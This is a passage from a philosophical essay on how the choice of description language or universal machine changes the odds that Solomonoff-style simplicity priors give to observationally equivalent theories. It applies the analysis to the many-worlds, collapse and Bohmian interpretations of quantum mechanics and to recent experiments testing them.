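Sterkenburg states a theorem that extends this to universal machines. One way to construct a Solomonoff predictor is to choose a universal machine and feed it random bits. Another is to give each theory in a very broad pool a positive weight, using any rule that a computer can carry out, and then take the weighted average of the theories' forecasts. By the theorem, the two methods yield exactly the same set of predictors. Choosing a machine is in effect choosing a prior, so measuring lengths doesn't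 avoid the free choice of a prior that Bayesians already had.

Even on a fixed machine, the odds depend on how one turns descriptions into weights. The usual simplicity prior uses only the shortest description. Lang prefers the probability that random bits will spell out any description of the theory, so a theory gains weight if it has many descriptions. Suppose T2 has 2^25 descriptions of 120 bits in L, perhaps because it can be written in many coordinate systems. Together they weigh 2^(−95). If T1 has only one description, of 100 bits, T2 is ahead by 32 to 1, whereas the usual rule put T1 ahead by a million to 1 in the same language. Lang also describes a proof that changing the machine can change his weights by more than any fixed factor, so no translation constant limits the change.

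Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that the proofs that Solomonoff's predictors are reliable depend on the preference for simplicity at all. The proof that their forecasts converge to the true probabilities requires only that the predictor give the true theory some positive weight, whether or not short theories get more weight than long ones. He adds that one can generate the programs with a biased coin instead of a fair one, so that their weights are no longer 2 to the power of minus their length, and still obtain the same set of predictors by varying the machine.

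Commenters on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, a 2014 forum post, similarly pointed out that one can pair up long and short programs, swap the weights within each pair, and keep the guarantees. They added that some preference for simplicity remains. At most 1,000 theories can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so in an infinite pool nearly all the long theories must be very improbable. But this does not determine which of two particular theories should have more weight.

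A defender of simplicity can reply that weights affect how fast a predictor learns, even if they don't affect where it ends up. The bound on a predictor's extra loss is tighter when the true theory has more weight, so a predictor that favors short theories has a better guarantee when the true theory is short. Lang reports a stronger result. No weighting that a program can approximate from below gives any theory more than a fixed multiple of the weight it gets from its shortest description. The usual simplicity prior's bound is therefore never much worse than that of any other such weighting, whichever theory is true. Sterkenburg is right about eventual convergence but understates the value of a good prior when data are scarce. Neither point helps to choose between T1 and T2, because the predictor learns their shared forecasts equally fast however it divides the weight between them. Lang still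 concludes that the usual simplicity prior is "ultimately arbitrary", because so many other weightings lead to the same forecasts up to a constant factor.

Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff as saying that he had long regarded the subjectivity of the choice of machine as "a serious flaw in the concept" and had tried to find an objective machine. He eventually treated the choice as a way of putting prior information into the predictor. Experience can correct that information if it concerns which predictions will come true, but not if it concerns only whether T1 or T2 is true, because both theories predict the same observations.

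## Attempts to single out one description language

If one description language were correct, the odds it gives between theories that predict the same observations would be correct too. People have proposed several ways to find such a language. Some claims, however, can be ranked by logic alone, without a description language.

### What logic settles on its own

If theory A logically entails theory B, then B is true whenever A is, so B is at least as probable as A under every prior. For example, "Newton's laws hold" is at least as probable as "Newton's laws hold and the universe is at rest", regardless of the description language.

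This rule does not rank rest against drift. Full rivals contradict each other, so one can entail the other only if the first is impossible. In *Parsimony*, the philosopher Elliott Sober compares three theories of an effect. The first is that A and B together cause it, the second is that A causes it, with no mention of B, and the third is that A causes it and B does not. The second is more probable than the first if A and B are independent, but no theorem makes the third more probable than the first. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the first comparison the "razor of silence" and the second the "razor of denial".

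Suppose one theory consists of certain laws and nothing else, and its rival adds undetectable particles. A reasoner who gives the laws a probability of 0.5 may assign 0.4 to the first theory and 0.1 to the second, or the reverse. Both splits obey the rule, since neither theory's probability exceeds 0.5.

Entailment can even count against simplicity. Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher priors, so that "the data follow a straight line" would beat "the data follow y = a + bx + cx²". Karl Popper objected that every straight line satisfies the second equation with c = 0, so the second claim must be at least as probable. This objection doesn't apply to comparing c = 0 with c ≠ 0, because the two are incompatible. But Sober asks why we should then expect c to be exactly zero. We wouldn't expect a pin dropped on a mile-long line to land exactly at its start. The simplicity prior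 avoids Popper's objection in the same way, because it compares complete theories that exclude one another, so entailment can't help rank them.

### Preferring small machines

An obvious way to choose a machine is to take the simplest. John Tromp designed a language for this purpose in 2004 and describes it in *Binary Lambda Calculus*. Its programs consist only of variables, function definitions, and applications of one function to another. The language's published self-interpreter, a program that can run any program written in the language, is 232 bits long.

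A limit on machine size would exclude the rigged language L', which names T2 with a single 0. Any machine for L' has to contain T2's 120-bit description, so it is larger than it needs to be. Favouring a longer theory would add more to the machine's size, which makes the rigging easier to notice.

But 232 bits is more than eleven times a 20-bit gap between two theories. An interpreter for another small language, written in Tromp's, would probably be about as long, and the invariance theorem allows description lengths to shift by up to that much. This is only an upper limit, and two small languages might well rank a given pair of theories the same way. Still, a tiny change to the language can be enough to reverse a ranking. Tromp's code uses 00 for a function definition, 01 for an application, and 10, 110, 1110 and so on for variables. An equally simple code uses 0 for a definition, 10 for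 an application, and 110, 1110 and so on for variables. This makes every definition one bit shorter and every variable one bit longer.

Suppose two theories take 300 and 320 bits in Tromp's code. The first has 40 more variables than definitions, and the second has 10 more. In the new code they take 340 and 330 bits, so odds of a million to one for the first theory have become odds of about a thousand to one for the second. (The figures are invented, and they assume that neither theory has a shorter description in the new code.)

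Which machine counts as "smallest" also depends on how one measures size. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, gives compact interpreters for two languages, but choosing between them would require a third language in which to compare their sizes. Comparing the length of each machine's self-interpreter in its own language does not work either. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, uses a machine that starts afresh on the rest of its input when it reads a 0, and runs the rest on another universal machine when it reads a 1. The single bit 0 makes this machine imitate itself, whichever universal machine is used as the other one, so even a rigged machine can have a one-bit self-interpreter.

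### Averaging over all machines

Instead of choosing one universal machine, one could average over all of them. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight, and the average needs a rule for weighting them. Markus Müller proposed deriving the weights from how easily the machines simulate one another.

He starts with a machine rigged in the same way as L', except that its "0" prints a string of a million random bits. The rigged machine can imitate an ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. If this holds in general, unnatural machines are hard to imitate and should get little weight.

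Müller turns this into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads a random bit and from then on behaves like some machine, possibly a different one. The walk then moves to that machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, regardless of where it started, those shares would be natural weights.

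He proves that the walk does not settle. He constructs a chain of universal machines in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, the third reads three, and so on. If all of a machine's bits are 0, the walk returns to an ordinary machine. Otherwise, it moves to the next machine in the chain. The chances of leaving the chain are 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and they shrink so fast that a walk entering at the first machine has about a 29 percent chance of never leaving. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at each machine goes to zero.

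The walk does settle within some smaller collections of machines. In one of Müller's examples, a chosen string of bits resets every machine in the collection to the same reference machine. But someone has to choose the string and the reference machine, and Müller proves that no such collection is uniquely natural. If a collection works, exchanging the names of two outputs on all its machines gives another collection that works equally well, with the probabilities of those two outputs exchanged.

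If exchanging the names of T1 and T2 leaves the collection unchanged, the two theories have exactly equal probability. If not, the exchange produces another collection that works equally well and reverses the odds. Even odds fail as a general compromise because the same reasoning applies to every other renaming. A collection that no renaming altered would have to give infinitely many strings the same probability, and the total can only be finite if that probability is zero.

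Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, but he argues that any method has to encode objects as strings, and that no particular encoding is required. For example, a description of a box of gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. In a later paper, *Law without law* (2017), he fixes one universal machine as his reference.

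### Tying basic terms to measurements

Renaming would be harder if the basic terms of a theory had to match things that people can measure. Luigi Scorzato has developed this idea since 2012. He uses it to counter a trick that makes any theory look simple by gathering all its equations into one symbol, Ξ, and writing the whole theory as Ξ = 0. *A simple model of scientific progress* (Scorzato 2016) applies the trick to the Standard Model of particle physics, whose lengthy equations and roughly thirty free parameters become one very short law with no parameters in the new notation.

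He answers that nobody can measure Ξ directly. A direct measurement has a central value and one unbroken range of error, as when a thermometer shows that a room is at 20 ± 1 °C, never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". An ordinary measurement translated into Ξ generally has a range of error that is split into separate pieces, and widening the range to cover the gaps makes the measurement less accurate.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, builds a measure of complexity on this. Every formulation of a theory must list basic quantities that people can measure directly, with unbroken ranges of error, and these must be enough to define everything else the theory treats as measurable. The theory's complexity is the length of its assumptions in the shortest such formulation, in any language, that is logically equivalent to the original and keeps all its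 measurements at the same precision.

The 2025 version of the proposal also gives a definite disadvantage to Goodman's "grue" (green before 2030, blue afterwards). In 2012 Scorzato had conceded that measurability alone did not rule out "all emeralds are grue". Suppose someone examines an emerald at midnight as 2030 begins, with a clock that may be a minute off, and finds it green. In ordinary terms the result is a single range of colours and times, but in Goodman's terms it splits in two, because the emerald is grue if the true time was before midnight and "bleen" (blue before 2030, green afterwards) if it was after. Scorzato argues that an equally precise direct detector of grue would require new physical laws and at least one more basic quantity, which makes the grue theory longer.

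He extends the point to history with the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters could shorten the theory by redefining "people" to leave out everyone who claims to have lived there. But to keep their other results accurate, they would have to ask about Bielefeld in every survey on any subject.

In all these examples, the redefinition interferes with measurement. The trick still works when theories share all their measurable content and differ only in terms that cannot be measured. Let V be the velocity of Newton's universe through absolute space. In one theory, the universe is at rest, so V = 0. In another, it drifts at a particular velocity v, so V = v, which becomes Z = 0 if Z is defined as V minus v. Nobody can measure V or Z, so the redefinition doesn't break up any range of error. Each theory can be formulated as briefly as the other,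 and Scorzato compares the shortest formulations in any language, so the two tie in simplicity. His rule discards a theory only if a rival is strictly better in simplicity or accuracy and no worse in the other, so it keeps both.

An extra postulate about undetectable particles could likewise shrink to about one symbol. Scorzato says that for concepts nobody can measure, the choice of what counts as an unbroken range is too arbitrary to be useful. He adopts simplicity as a working assumption that describes how scientists choose between theories, not as a sign of truth. Even if his measure did separate two equivalent theories, turning the difference in length into odds would require a further argument.

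### Keeping the established vocabulary

Goodman's own answer to his riddle was that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it, and words that apply to the same things, in many past predictions, while "grue" has no such record. He accepted that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past, and asked only why people extend "green" and not "grue" to new emeralds.

A description language could follow the same principle by giving short codes to terms that scientists already use. This would exclude grue and L' without any theory of machines. It would also match how scientists judge simplicity in practice, which is in ordinary scientific language. Scorzato thinks they are right to do so, because radical reformulations are rarely practical and probably wouldn't make a theory much simpler.

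Entrenchment has serious problems as a general rule for choosing a description language. Scorzato asks how to count past uses, and whether an experiment that someone repeats at home thousands of times a day should outweigh one that took twenty years to prepare at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He also points out that an old theory patched with many exceptions uses more entrenched terms than a simple new one. A strict entrenchment rule would have counted against quarks when physicists first proposed them.

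Past predictions cannot favor one equivalent theory over another, because both predict the same observations. "At rest" is as entrenched as any phrase in physics, but people entrenched it by describing things at rest relative to the ground or to some other body. No successful prediction made by assuming absolute rest would have failed if physicists had assumed absolute drift instead. If Newton had preferred a drifting universe, physicists might have had a short word for its velocity, and all their predictions would have been the same.

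### Learning the language from past success

A more systematic approach is to learn the language from past problems. Each of several languages gets a prior weight, which increases if successful theories turned out to be short in that language. If the true theory is 5 bits shorter in one language than in another in each of ten separate problems, the first language's weight grows by a factor of up to 2^50 relative to the second's. One could then use the first language to compare theories that no experiment can separate.

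This is a reasonable way to learn which theories to try first in a new field. It can't choose between two languages that differ only in how they divide weight among equivalent theories. Take L again, in which T1 takes 100 bits and T2 takes 120, and let L* be L with those two names exchanged. The exchange alters no forecast, so no record of success can change the odds between the languages. If a reasoner starts with 9 to 1 in favour of L, the overall odds between T1 and T2 are

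(0.9 × 2^(−100) + 0.1 × 2^(−120)) / (0.9 × 2^(−120) + 0.1 × 2^(−100)) ≈ 9

The odds of a million to one that L gave T1 have dropped to about 9 to 1, and no amount of data will change them. They are now almost exactly the odds between the languages.

L and L* can each be described from the other by exchanging the same two names, so calling either one the exception already requires a preferred language. Goodman's riddle therefore arises again for the argument that favors L because it has a good record with short theories in general and L* looks like L with an exception added.

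### Neth's dilemma

Predictors based on different machines almost surely converge in their forecasts, so a defender of Solomonoff's method may say that we don't need to single out a language. This reply doesn't help with equivalent theories, because their odds don't depend on forecasts. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that it also fails for forecasts once someone tries to use the method.

No program can compute a Solomonoff prior exactly, so the usual response is to approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for shorter programs after a fixed time. But an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that any prior a computer can calculate gives zero probability to some infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that a computer can generate. To generate such a sequence, a program checks at each step which digit the prior makes more probable and writes the other one. The prior never gives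 the next digit a probability above one half, so it gives the first 20 digits a probability of at most about one in a million, and this probability shrinks toward zero as the sequence continues. A true Solomonoff prior would give the infinite sequence a positive probability.

One approximation can rule out something to which another gives positive probability. The convergence theorem doesn't apply to such a pair, because it requires that neither predictor do this to the other. A later theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that the second approximation must give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data. Neth's dilemma is that Solomonoff's method offers either guaranteed convergence, with priors that nobody can compute, or computable priors without that guarantee.

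Two computable priors may still converge in practice. One could also permit only approximations that share their blind spots, but this rules out some computable sequences in advance, and the method was supposed to learn them all. Another reply is that the approximations are just calculating tools and the reasoner's real prior is the uncomputable one. Neth doubts that a physical system could have such a prior. If he is right, the choice of language can indefinitely affect a real system's forecasts, as well as its odds between equivalent theories.

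### Testing a ranking across languages

None of these proposals singles out one language, but several give reasons to exclude some languages. Size limits count against machines with long theories built in, and measurability counts against grue. This suggests a more modest test, in which a family of languages is stated before the theories are compared and a ranking is trusted only if it holds in every language in the family.

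The invariance theorem gives one way to show that a ranking holds in every language in a family. Suppose that switching from a reference language to any other language in the family changes the length of a theory's shortest description by at most c bits. Two theories then keep their ranking if their lengths in the reference language differ by more than 2c bits. A 20-bit gap is enough only if c is below 10. If c is 232 bits, the length of Tromp's self-interpreter, the gap has to exceed 464 bits. Checking every language directly can show that a ranking with a smaller gap also holds. In practice, such checks compare the shortest descriptions anyone has found, because no program can find the shortest possible description in every case.

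Newton's universes illustrate the test. The codes considered are all those that mark rest and drift with between 1 and 10 bits each, and then use 60 more bits to specify a drift velocity. Rest is at least 51 bits shorter than any particular drift velocity in every such code, so that ranking passes. The ranking of rest against drift at any velocity fails, because the odds range from 512 to 1 for rest to 512 to 1 for drift, depending on the code.

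Even the first result depends on which codes the family includes. All the codes in this family give the short description to V = 0. If we add a code that measures velocity from a different starting point, as Z does, that code gives the short description to a universe drifting at v, and the ranking of rest above that drift fails too. Keeping the ranking requires a reason to leave that code out, and Newton's laws provide none, since they work equally well from either starting point. Only the entailment rule passes in every family.

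## Interpretations of quantum mechanics

Physicists agree on how to calculate with quantum mechanics, but not on what the calculations describe. Three of the best-known accounts are collapse on measurement, many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics. Each has defenders who call it the simplest. If all three predict the same observations, their ranking under a simplicity prior depends on the description language.

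### One spin measurement

Silver atoms have a property called spin. When an experimenter sends one through a suitably shaped magnet, it swerves up or down and hits one of two detectors. Quantum mechanics describes the atom beforehand by a *wavefunction*, which gives each possibility a number called an amplitude:

a |up⟩ + b |down⟩, where a² + b² = 1

By the *Born rule*, the atom goes up with probability a² and down with probability b². (Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but positive ones are enough here.) The measurement is fair if both squares equal one half.

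Between measurements, the wavefunction follows Schrödinger's equation. The equation is linear, so if "up" leads to one result and "down" to another, the sum of the two leads to the sum of the results. For the atom, the detectors and the person watching them, this gives

a |up, upper detector clicks, observer sees "up"⟩ + b |down, lower detector clicks, observer sees "down"⟩

Yet the observer reports only one click. The three accounts explain this differently.

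Textbooks usually teach the Copenhagen interpretation, which includes *collapse on measurement*. On this view, Schrödinger's equation stops applying when someone measures the atom, and one term disappears at random. Each term's chance of remaining is its squared amplitude.

According to *many-worlds*, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both terms remain, and each contains an observer who sees one click. The detectors disturb the air and light around them, which soon makes the two terms, or branches, so different that they no longer interfere with each other. Because of this process, called *decoherence*, neither observer can detect the other.

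*Bohmian mechanics*, which David Bohm published in 1952, also keeps both terms, but adds particles that always have definite positions. The wavefunction guides them by the rule

v = j / ρ

where v is a particle's velocity, ρ is the squared size of the wavefunction at its position, and j is the flow of that quantity. The magnet splits the wave into two packets, and the atom ends up in one of them. Which one depends on where it started. In the simplest fair case, the atoms that start in the upper half of the wave go up.

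Bohmian mechanics matches the Born rule if the particles' starting positions are distributed according to ρ, an assumption called *quantum equilibrium*. The distribution of particles moving at velocity v obeys the same conservation law as ρ, so the two stay matched. The packet with squared amplitude a² therefore contains the atom with probability a². Detectors and pointers are also made of particles, and *Why Bohmian Mechanics?* (Gisin, 2018) uses this fact to explain how the theory reproduces quantum correlations that seem to conflict with its continuous trajectories.

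The interpretations also agree about later measurements. After an "up" result, physicists calculate with the "up" term alone. On the collapse account, the other term is gone. In many-worlds, it no longer interferes with the "up" term, and in Bohmian mechanics, it is an empty wave too far from the particles to guide them.

### Yudkowsky's argument that many-worlds is simpler

A common complaint about many-worlds is that it violates Occam's razor by multiplying universes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, replied in *Decoherence is Simple* (2008) that a simplicity prior penalises long programs, not programs that use a lot of memory. Schrödinger's equation generates all the branches, so a program for many-worlds doesn't have to list them.

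He penalises theories for the length of their code but not for the memory they use. A 0 at one place in a program excludes a 1 at the same place, so a fixed amount of probability has to be divided among more possible programs as their length increases. Using more memory excludes nothing. A theory is therefore penalised for what it has to mention explicitly. For example, a room at 22 °C contains a vast number of molecules, but nobody needs to specify their positions to predict the thermometer reading. A razor that penalises size has also misled people before, when they objected that distant galaxies would add too many stars.

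Yudkowsky's best example is a spaceship that travels so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents any further contact with it. If simplicity meant having few objects, we should believe that the ship vanishes at that moment. But the laws we have already tested imply that it continues, and making it vanish would take an extra law. (The crew would notice the difference, so the two theories aren't strictly observationally equivalent, but nobody left behind could ever tell them apart.)

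This answers the complaint about the number of worlds for anyone who measures simplicity by description length, but it does not yet show that many-worlds has a shorter description than its rivals. Yudkowsky argues that it does because collapse, like the vanishing ship, is an extra law, but he doesn't write out the programs or count their bits. The entailment rule can't be used to rank the theories either, because "Schrödinger's equation always holds" and "it fails at measurements" contradict each other. Yudkowsky also leaves open why some outcomes are more likely than others if versions of us see all of them.

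### Counting the bits of one observed history

The usual objection is that Solomonoff's method compares programs by whether they output the observations someone has actually made. A program that only evolves the wavefunction holds every possible series of detector clicks in memory. To print one of them, it must also specify which branch to read.

In many-worlds, N fair spin measurements produce 2^N branches with equal amplitudes, so the address of one branch takes N bits. A collapse program also needs N bits, because short code cannot produce the particular random sequence that occurred. If the fixed parts of the programs take M bits for many-worlds and C bits for collapse, the full lengths are M + N and C + N. The odds in favour of many-worlds are therefore 2^(C − M) to 1, regardless of the number of measurements.

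Bohmian mechanics needs the same N bits, to specify the starting positions finely enough to settle every outcome.

| | What the N bits specify | Fixed code besides Schrödinger's equation |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse on measurement | The random choice at each measurement | A rule for when and how terms disappear |
| Many-worlds | The branch to follow at each split | A rule for finding branches and reading observations from them |
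| Bohmian mechanics | The particles' starting positions | The guiding rule and the distribution of starting positions |

Some versions of Solomonoff's method use programs that output probabilities instead of definite digits. Each theory then gives the observed series a likelihood of 2^(−N). The N bits now count in the likelihood instead of the prior, and the posterior odds stay the same.

The objection therefore shows that many-worlds also needs input bits to specify random outcomes, but it gives no reason to prefer collapse. The ranking depends on the length of each theory's fixed code, and the difference may be tiny. Two programs could both evolve the wavefunction, find the terms that correspond to different detector readings, use the next input bit to choose a term, and print its reading. The collapse program then erases the other terms, while the many-worlds program leaves them in memory.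 If the terms never interfere again, both programs print the same thing. Erasing takes an extra instruction in some languages, but in a language whose "choose" command overwrites its input, keeping the other terms would take the extra instruction.

A defender of many-worlds can reply that finding and reading branches isn't part of physics, because the world contains only the wavefunction and the address describes where in it an observer is. The collapse account, by contrast, needs a rule about measurements as a law of nature. If only laws count, the many-worlds description is shorter by the whole length of that rule. If the description must include everything needed to get from the laws to an observation, most of that advantage disappears. Solomonoff's method in its original form does not determine which description to use. It weighs programs by their length and output, not by whether they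 keep unused branches in memory.

### Whether the Born rule comes free

The count is less simple when the outcomes aren't equally likely. Suppose "up" has probability 0.9. An efficient code uses about 0.15 bits for each "up" and 3.3 bits for each "down", or 0.47 bits per measurement on average. A many-worlds program that gives every branch an equally long address uses one bit per measurement. After 100 measurements, its description is about 53 bits longer on average, because equal-length addresses amount to giving both outcomes probability 0.5. To match the efficient code, the program has to assign shorter addresses to branches with larger amplitudes, according to the Born rule.

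Some supporters of many-worlds argue that the Born rule, which sets the probability of a branch equal to its squared amplitude, follows from Schrödinger's equation and needs no code of its own. David Deutsch began one line of argument in 1999, and David Wallace developed it. They argue from symmetry that two branches with equal amplitudes should have equal probability, because exchanging them changes nothing relevant. If the "up" branch has a squared amplitude of 0.9 and the other branch has 0.1, a second quantum system can divide the "up" branch into nine, each with a squared amplitude of 0.1. Nine of the ten equal branches then contain "up", so its probability is 0.9.

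Critics reply that the argument relies on assumptions beyond the equation. One is that dividing a branch leaves its total probability unchanged. Someone who counts branches denies this, giving "up" a probability of 1/2 before the division and 9/10 after it. Wallace defends such assumptions as requirements of rational choice. His critics ask why someone who knows that every outcome will happen should treat squared amplitudes as probabilities at all.

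If a derivation of the Born rule assumes only principles of reasoning that everyone needs anyway, the many-worlds program doesn't have to include the rule. Otherwise it must include the rule, as a collapse program does. A successful derivation would shorten the many-worlds program only by the length of one short rule, but saving even ten bits would change the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

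### The comparison with Copernicus

Deutsch and other supporters also compare many-worlds to Copernican astronomy. One can describe the planets with the Earth at the centre, but only by spoiling the mathematics to keep a special place for ourselves. They think treating measurement as special is the same mistake. Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* (2012), accepts that many-worlds is the obvious reading of quantum mechanics if the theory applies to the whole universe and no discovery changes it, but he has two doubts about the comparison.

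He first points out that it's hard to imagine a discovery that would put the Earth back at the centre of the solar system, whereas evidence of a physical collapse process would eliminate all the other branches at once. Nobody has tested quantum mechanics on everyday objects in superposition, or on superpositions of clearly different gravitational fields. He would put the odds that the theory extends that far close to 50/50.

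The other doubt is whether it is parochial to prefer our own branch of the wavefunction. We can imagine flying above the solar system and seeing that the Earth is one planet among several, but nobody can step outside the wavefunction of the universe to compare its branches. It is therefore unclear from what standpoint the preference would look parochial.

Aaronson's doubt about future discoveries concerns theories that make different predictions, so experiments can resolve it. His doubt about standpoints would remain even if quantum mechanics passed every test. This second doubt weakens the case for many-worlds against a rival that makes identical predictions, but it is not a reason to prefer that rival.

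### Which terms the language has built in

A commenter on Aaronson's post suggested counting the kinds of object that a program would have to define. By that count, many-worlds needs only waves, and other interpretations need at least one more kind. But *On Bohmian Mechanics, Particle Creation, and Relativistic Space-Time* (Tumulka, 2018) calls Bohm's account "the simplest and most convincing explanation available". In an interview for *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025), the philosopher Décio Krause says of the Copenhagen interpretation, "It is the simplest we have".

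All three judgements could be correct, each in a different language. Suppose one language has built-in terms for wavefunctions, another for moving particles, and a third for measurements and their outcomes. The invented lengths in this table show how the ranking can change with the language.

| Built-in terms | Many-worlds | Bohmian mechanics | Collapse on measurement | Favourite, with odds against the runner-up |
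|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavefunctions | 100 bits | 140 bits | 160 bits | Many-worlds, 2^40 to 1 |
| Particles and their positions | 170 bits | 130 bits | 180 bits | Bohmian mechanics, 2^40 to 1 |
| Measurements and outcomes | 180 bits | 190 bits | 110 bits | Collapse, 2^70 to 1 |

In the particle language, a Bohmian can describe a detector by saying where its particles are. A many-worlds theorist has to explain how something that looks like a detector arises from a wave spread over all possible arrangements of particles. In the outcome language, "measurement" is one short word, but the other two theories need a long definition of it. Switching languages changes each length in the table by at most 80 bits, well within the 232 bits that the interpreter from the previous section would allow.

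Yudkowsky has a good answer to the third language. He warns that a short word can hide a complicated idea, as in the explanation "the woman down the street is a witch; she did it". He suggests asking how long the explanation would be for aliens who had never heard of witches. Those aliens would also need a long account of what counts as a measurement. This is a reason to distrust the low score for collapse, but it helps much less in choosing between waves and particles. Schrödinger's equation already refers to positions, and the Bohmian guiding rule is one short formula. Many-worlds does without that formula, but has to explain how to find familiar objects in the wavefunction.

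Bohmian mechanics also has infinitely many versions that no measurement of positions can tell apart. Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025), in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, explain that one can add to the flow j any extra flow that carries as much into each region as out of it, such as a steady swirl. The particles then follow different paths, but their density stays the same at every moment. The standard version looks simplest in the usual notation, much as a Newtonian universe at rest looks simpler than one that drifts.

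### Experiments on collapse

Gibney writes that all interpretations "broadly" predict the same results. Their predictions differ if collapse is a physical event, because Schrödinger's equation then fails somewhere, and an experiment could in principle detect the failure. If collapse is only an update of the observer's information, it cannot cause any deviation from the standard predictions.

GRW, proposed by GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber, is the best-known theory of physical collapse. In GRW, each particle's wavefunction shrinks to a small region at random moments, about 10^(−16) times per second according to *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026). At that rate, a lone particle collapses about once every 300 million years, but a pointer made of 10^23 particles has ten million collapses a second, each of which settles the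 position of the whole pointer. A later version, called CSL, makes the collapse continuous.

The random jolts should make charged particles give off faint X-rays. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for these X-rays with a dark matter detector that holds 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. The search found no significant excess in data from July to November 2021. In CSL, the strength of the radiation depends on the collapse rate divided by the square of the distance over which collapse acts. The new upper limit on this ratio is 0.003 per second per square metre, which is below the 0.01 given by GRW's original values and about 135 times stricter than the previous best limit.

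The original values are 9.1 standard deviations from the best fit. Under the usual approximation, this gives a likelihood ratio of about 2^60, or 60 bits of evidence, which is enough to cancel a 60-bit advantage in description length.

The result excludes those values only if the jolts are white noise, with equal strength at all frequencies. Aprile and colleagues note that more possibilities remain for versions with other kinds of noise or with friction. Other experiments look directly for a loss of interference, but their limits are much weaker. The limit in *A High-Contrast Bragg Atom Interferometer for Testing Continuous Spontaneous Localization* (2026) for collapse distances between 1 and 300 micrometres still allows a rate about a hundred billion times GRW's.

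A related model, by Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose, attributes collapse to gravity. It includes a minimum length, which must be at least 4.9 × 10^(−10) metres to fit the XENONnT data. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) explains that the version without an adjustable length sets it to the spread of an atomic nucleus, about 5 × 10^(−12) metres in germanium. That version had already failed a test in 2021. The limits apply to the white-noise dynamics, not to Penrose's more general estimate of how long a superposition lasts.

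Collapse theorists can't escape every test by making the effect weaker, because a theory with too little collapse would leave visible objects in superposition, which it was meant to prevent. Aprile and colleagues cite a common requirement that a barely visible disk of graphene should collapse within about a hundredth of a second, roughly the time resolution of the human eye. Experiments showing that collapse is too slow to meet this requirement would rule out the model.

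### Measuring an observer

Eugene Wigner imagined a more direct test in 1961. A friend measures a fair spin inside a sealed laboratory. If Schrödinger's equation holds throughout, the laboratory is now in a superposition of "friend sees up" and "friend sees down", with a definite relative phase between the two terms. Someone outside with complete control over the laboratory could check that phase with an interference measurement. Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics both predict that this measurement gives the same result in every run. If the friend's observation physically destroyed one term, that result would appear in only half the runs. If no collapse occurs, each run would supply one bit of evidence against collapse.

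Aaronson says the only way he knows to distinguish many-worlds from collapse at the level of the observer is to make an observer's mental states interfere, which we are extremely far from being able to do. He also wonders whether this is possible with a conscious being, since consciousness might require irreversible decoherence.

Later proposals add a second laboratory and entangle the two spins. In 2020, Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues proved that certain correlations between the laboratories have an upper limit if each friend's result is a single fact for everyone, the experimenters can choose their settings freely, and a choice made in one place does not affect distant results. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above this limit. Bong's team observed them in an experiment that used a photon's path as each friend, though few people would call a photon an observer. Observing them with a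 real observer would be strong evidence against the view that observation causes collapse. It would not distinguish many-worlds, which denies that results are single facts, from Bohmian mechanics, which allows distant influences.

### Bohmian mechanics outside equilibrium

Bohmian mechanics relies on quantum equilibrium to match the Born rule. Antony Valentini has argued since the early 1990s that matter reached this equilibrium over time and that no law requires it. Particles in the early universe could have started with a different distribution and then mixed until they fitted the Born rule. Any that escaped the mixing would behave differently and could even carry signals faster than light. Valentini has suggested looking for traces of the earlier distribution in the cosmic microwave background and in particles that have barely interacted since the early universe.

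Suppose atoms out of quantum equilibrium went up 60 percent of the time in a measurement where standard quantum mechanics predicts 50 percent. Each atom would supply about 0.03 bits of evidence on average, so roughly 700 atoms would overcome a 20-bit gap in description length. The name "Bohmian mechanics" therefore covers two theories. One postulates equilibrium and makes the same predictions as many-worlds. Valentini's version makes different predictions, although in ordinary matter the difference would have disappeared long ago.

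### The tunnelling experiment

*Energy–speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics* (Sharoglazova, Puplauskis and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against Bohmian mechanics that does not depend on leaving equilibrium. The group, based in the Netherlands, trapped light between two mirrors, where photons move sideways like particles with mass. A channel led the photons to a barrier too high for a classical particle of their energy to cross. The wavefunction extended a short way into the barrier, decaying exponentially. A second channel ran beside the first, beginning at the start of the barrier.

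Photons pass between the channels at a known rate J, so the share in the second channel can serve as a clock. For particles that travel a short distance x at speed v, the share should be (Jx/v)². The experimenters measured this share with a camera and calculated v. Inside the barrier they obtained speeds of the order of 2,000 kilometres per second, with higher speeds for photons with less energy. The velocity given by the Bohmian guiding rule, which they inferred from a separate interference measurement, was 59 ± 42 kilometres per second, consistent with zero.

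The whole abstract of *Comment on "Energy–speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"*, by Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025), reads "No, it does not." They point out that the reported speed comes entirely from the densities of photons in the two channels, and Bohmian mechanics predicts the same densities as standard quantum mechanics. They also estimate that light leaking through the mirrors gives the particles a Bohmian velocity of about 30 kilometres per second. In Physics World's *Experiment that may or may not disprove Bohmian mechanics*, Drezet says that the measured quantity merely has the units of a velocity.

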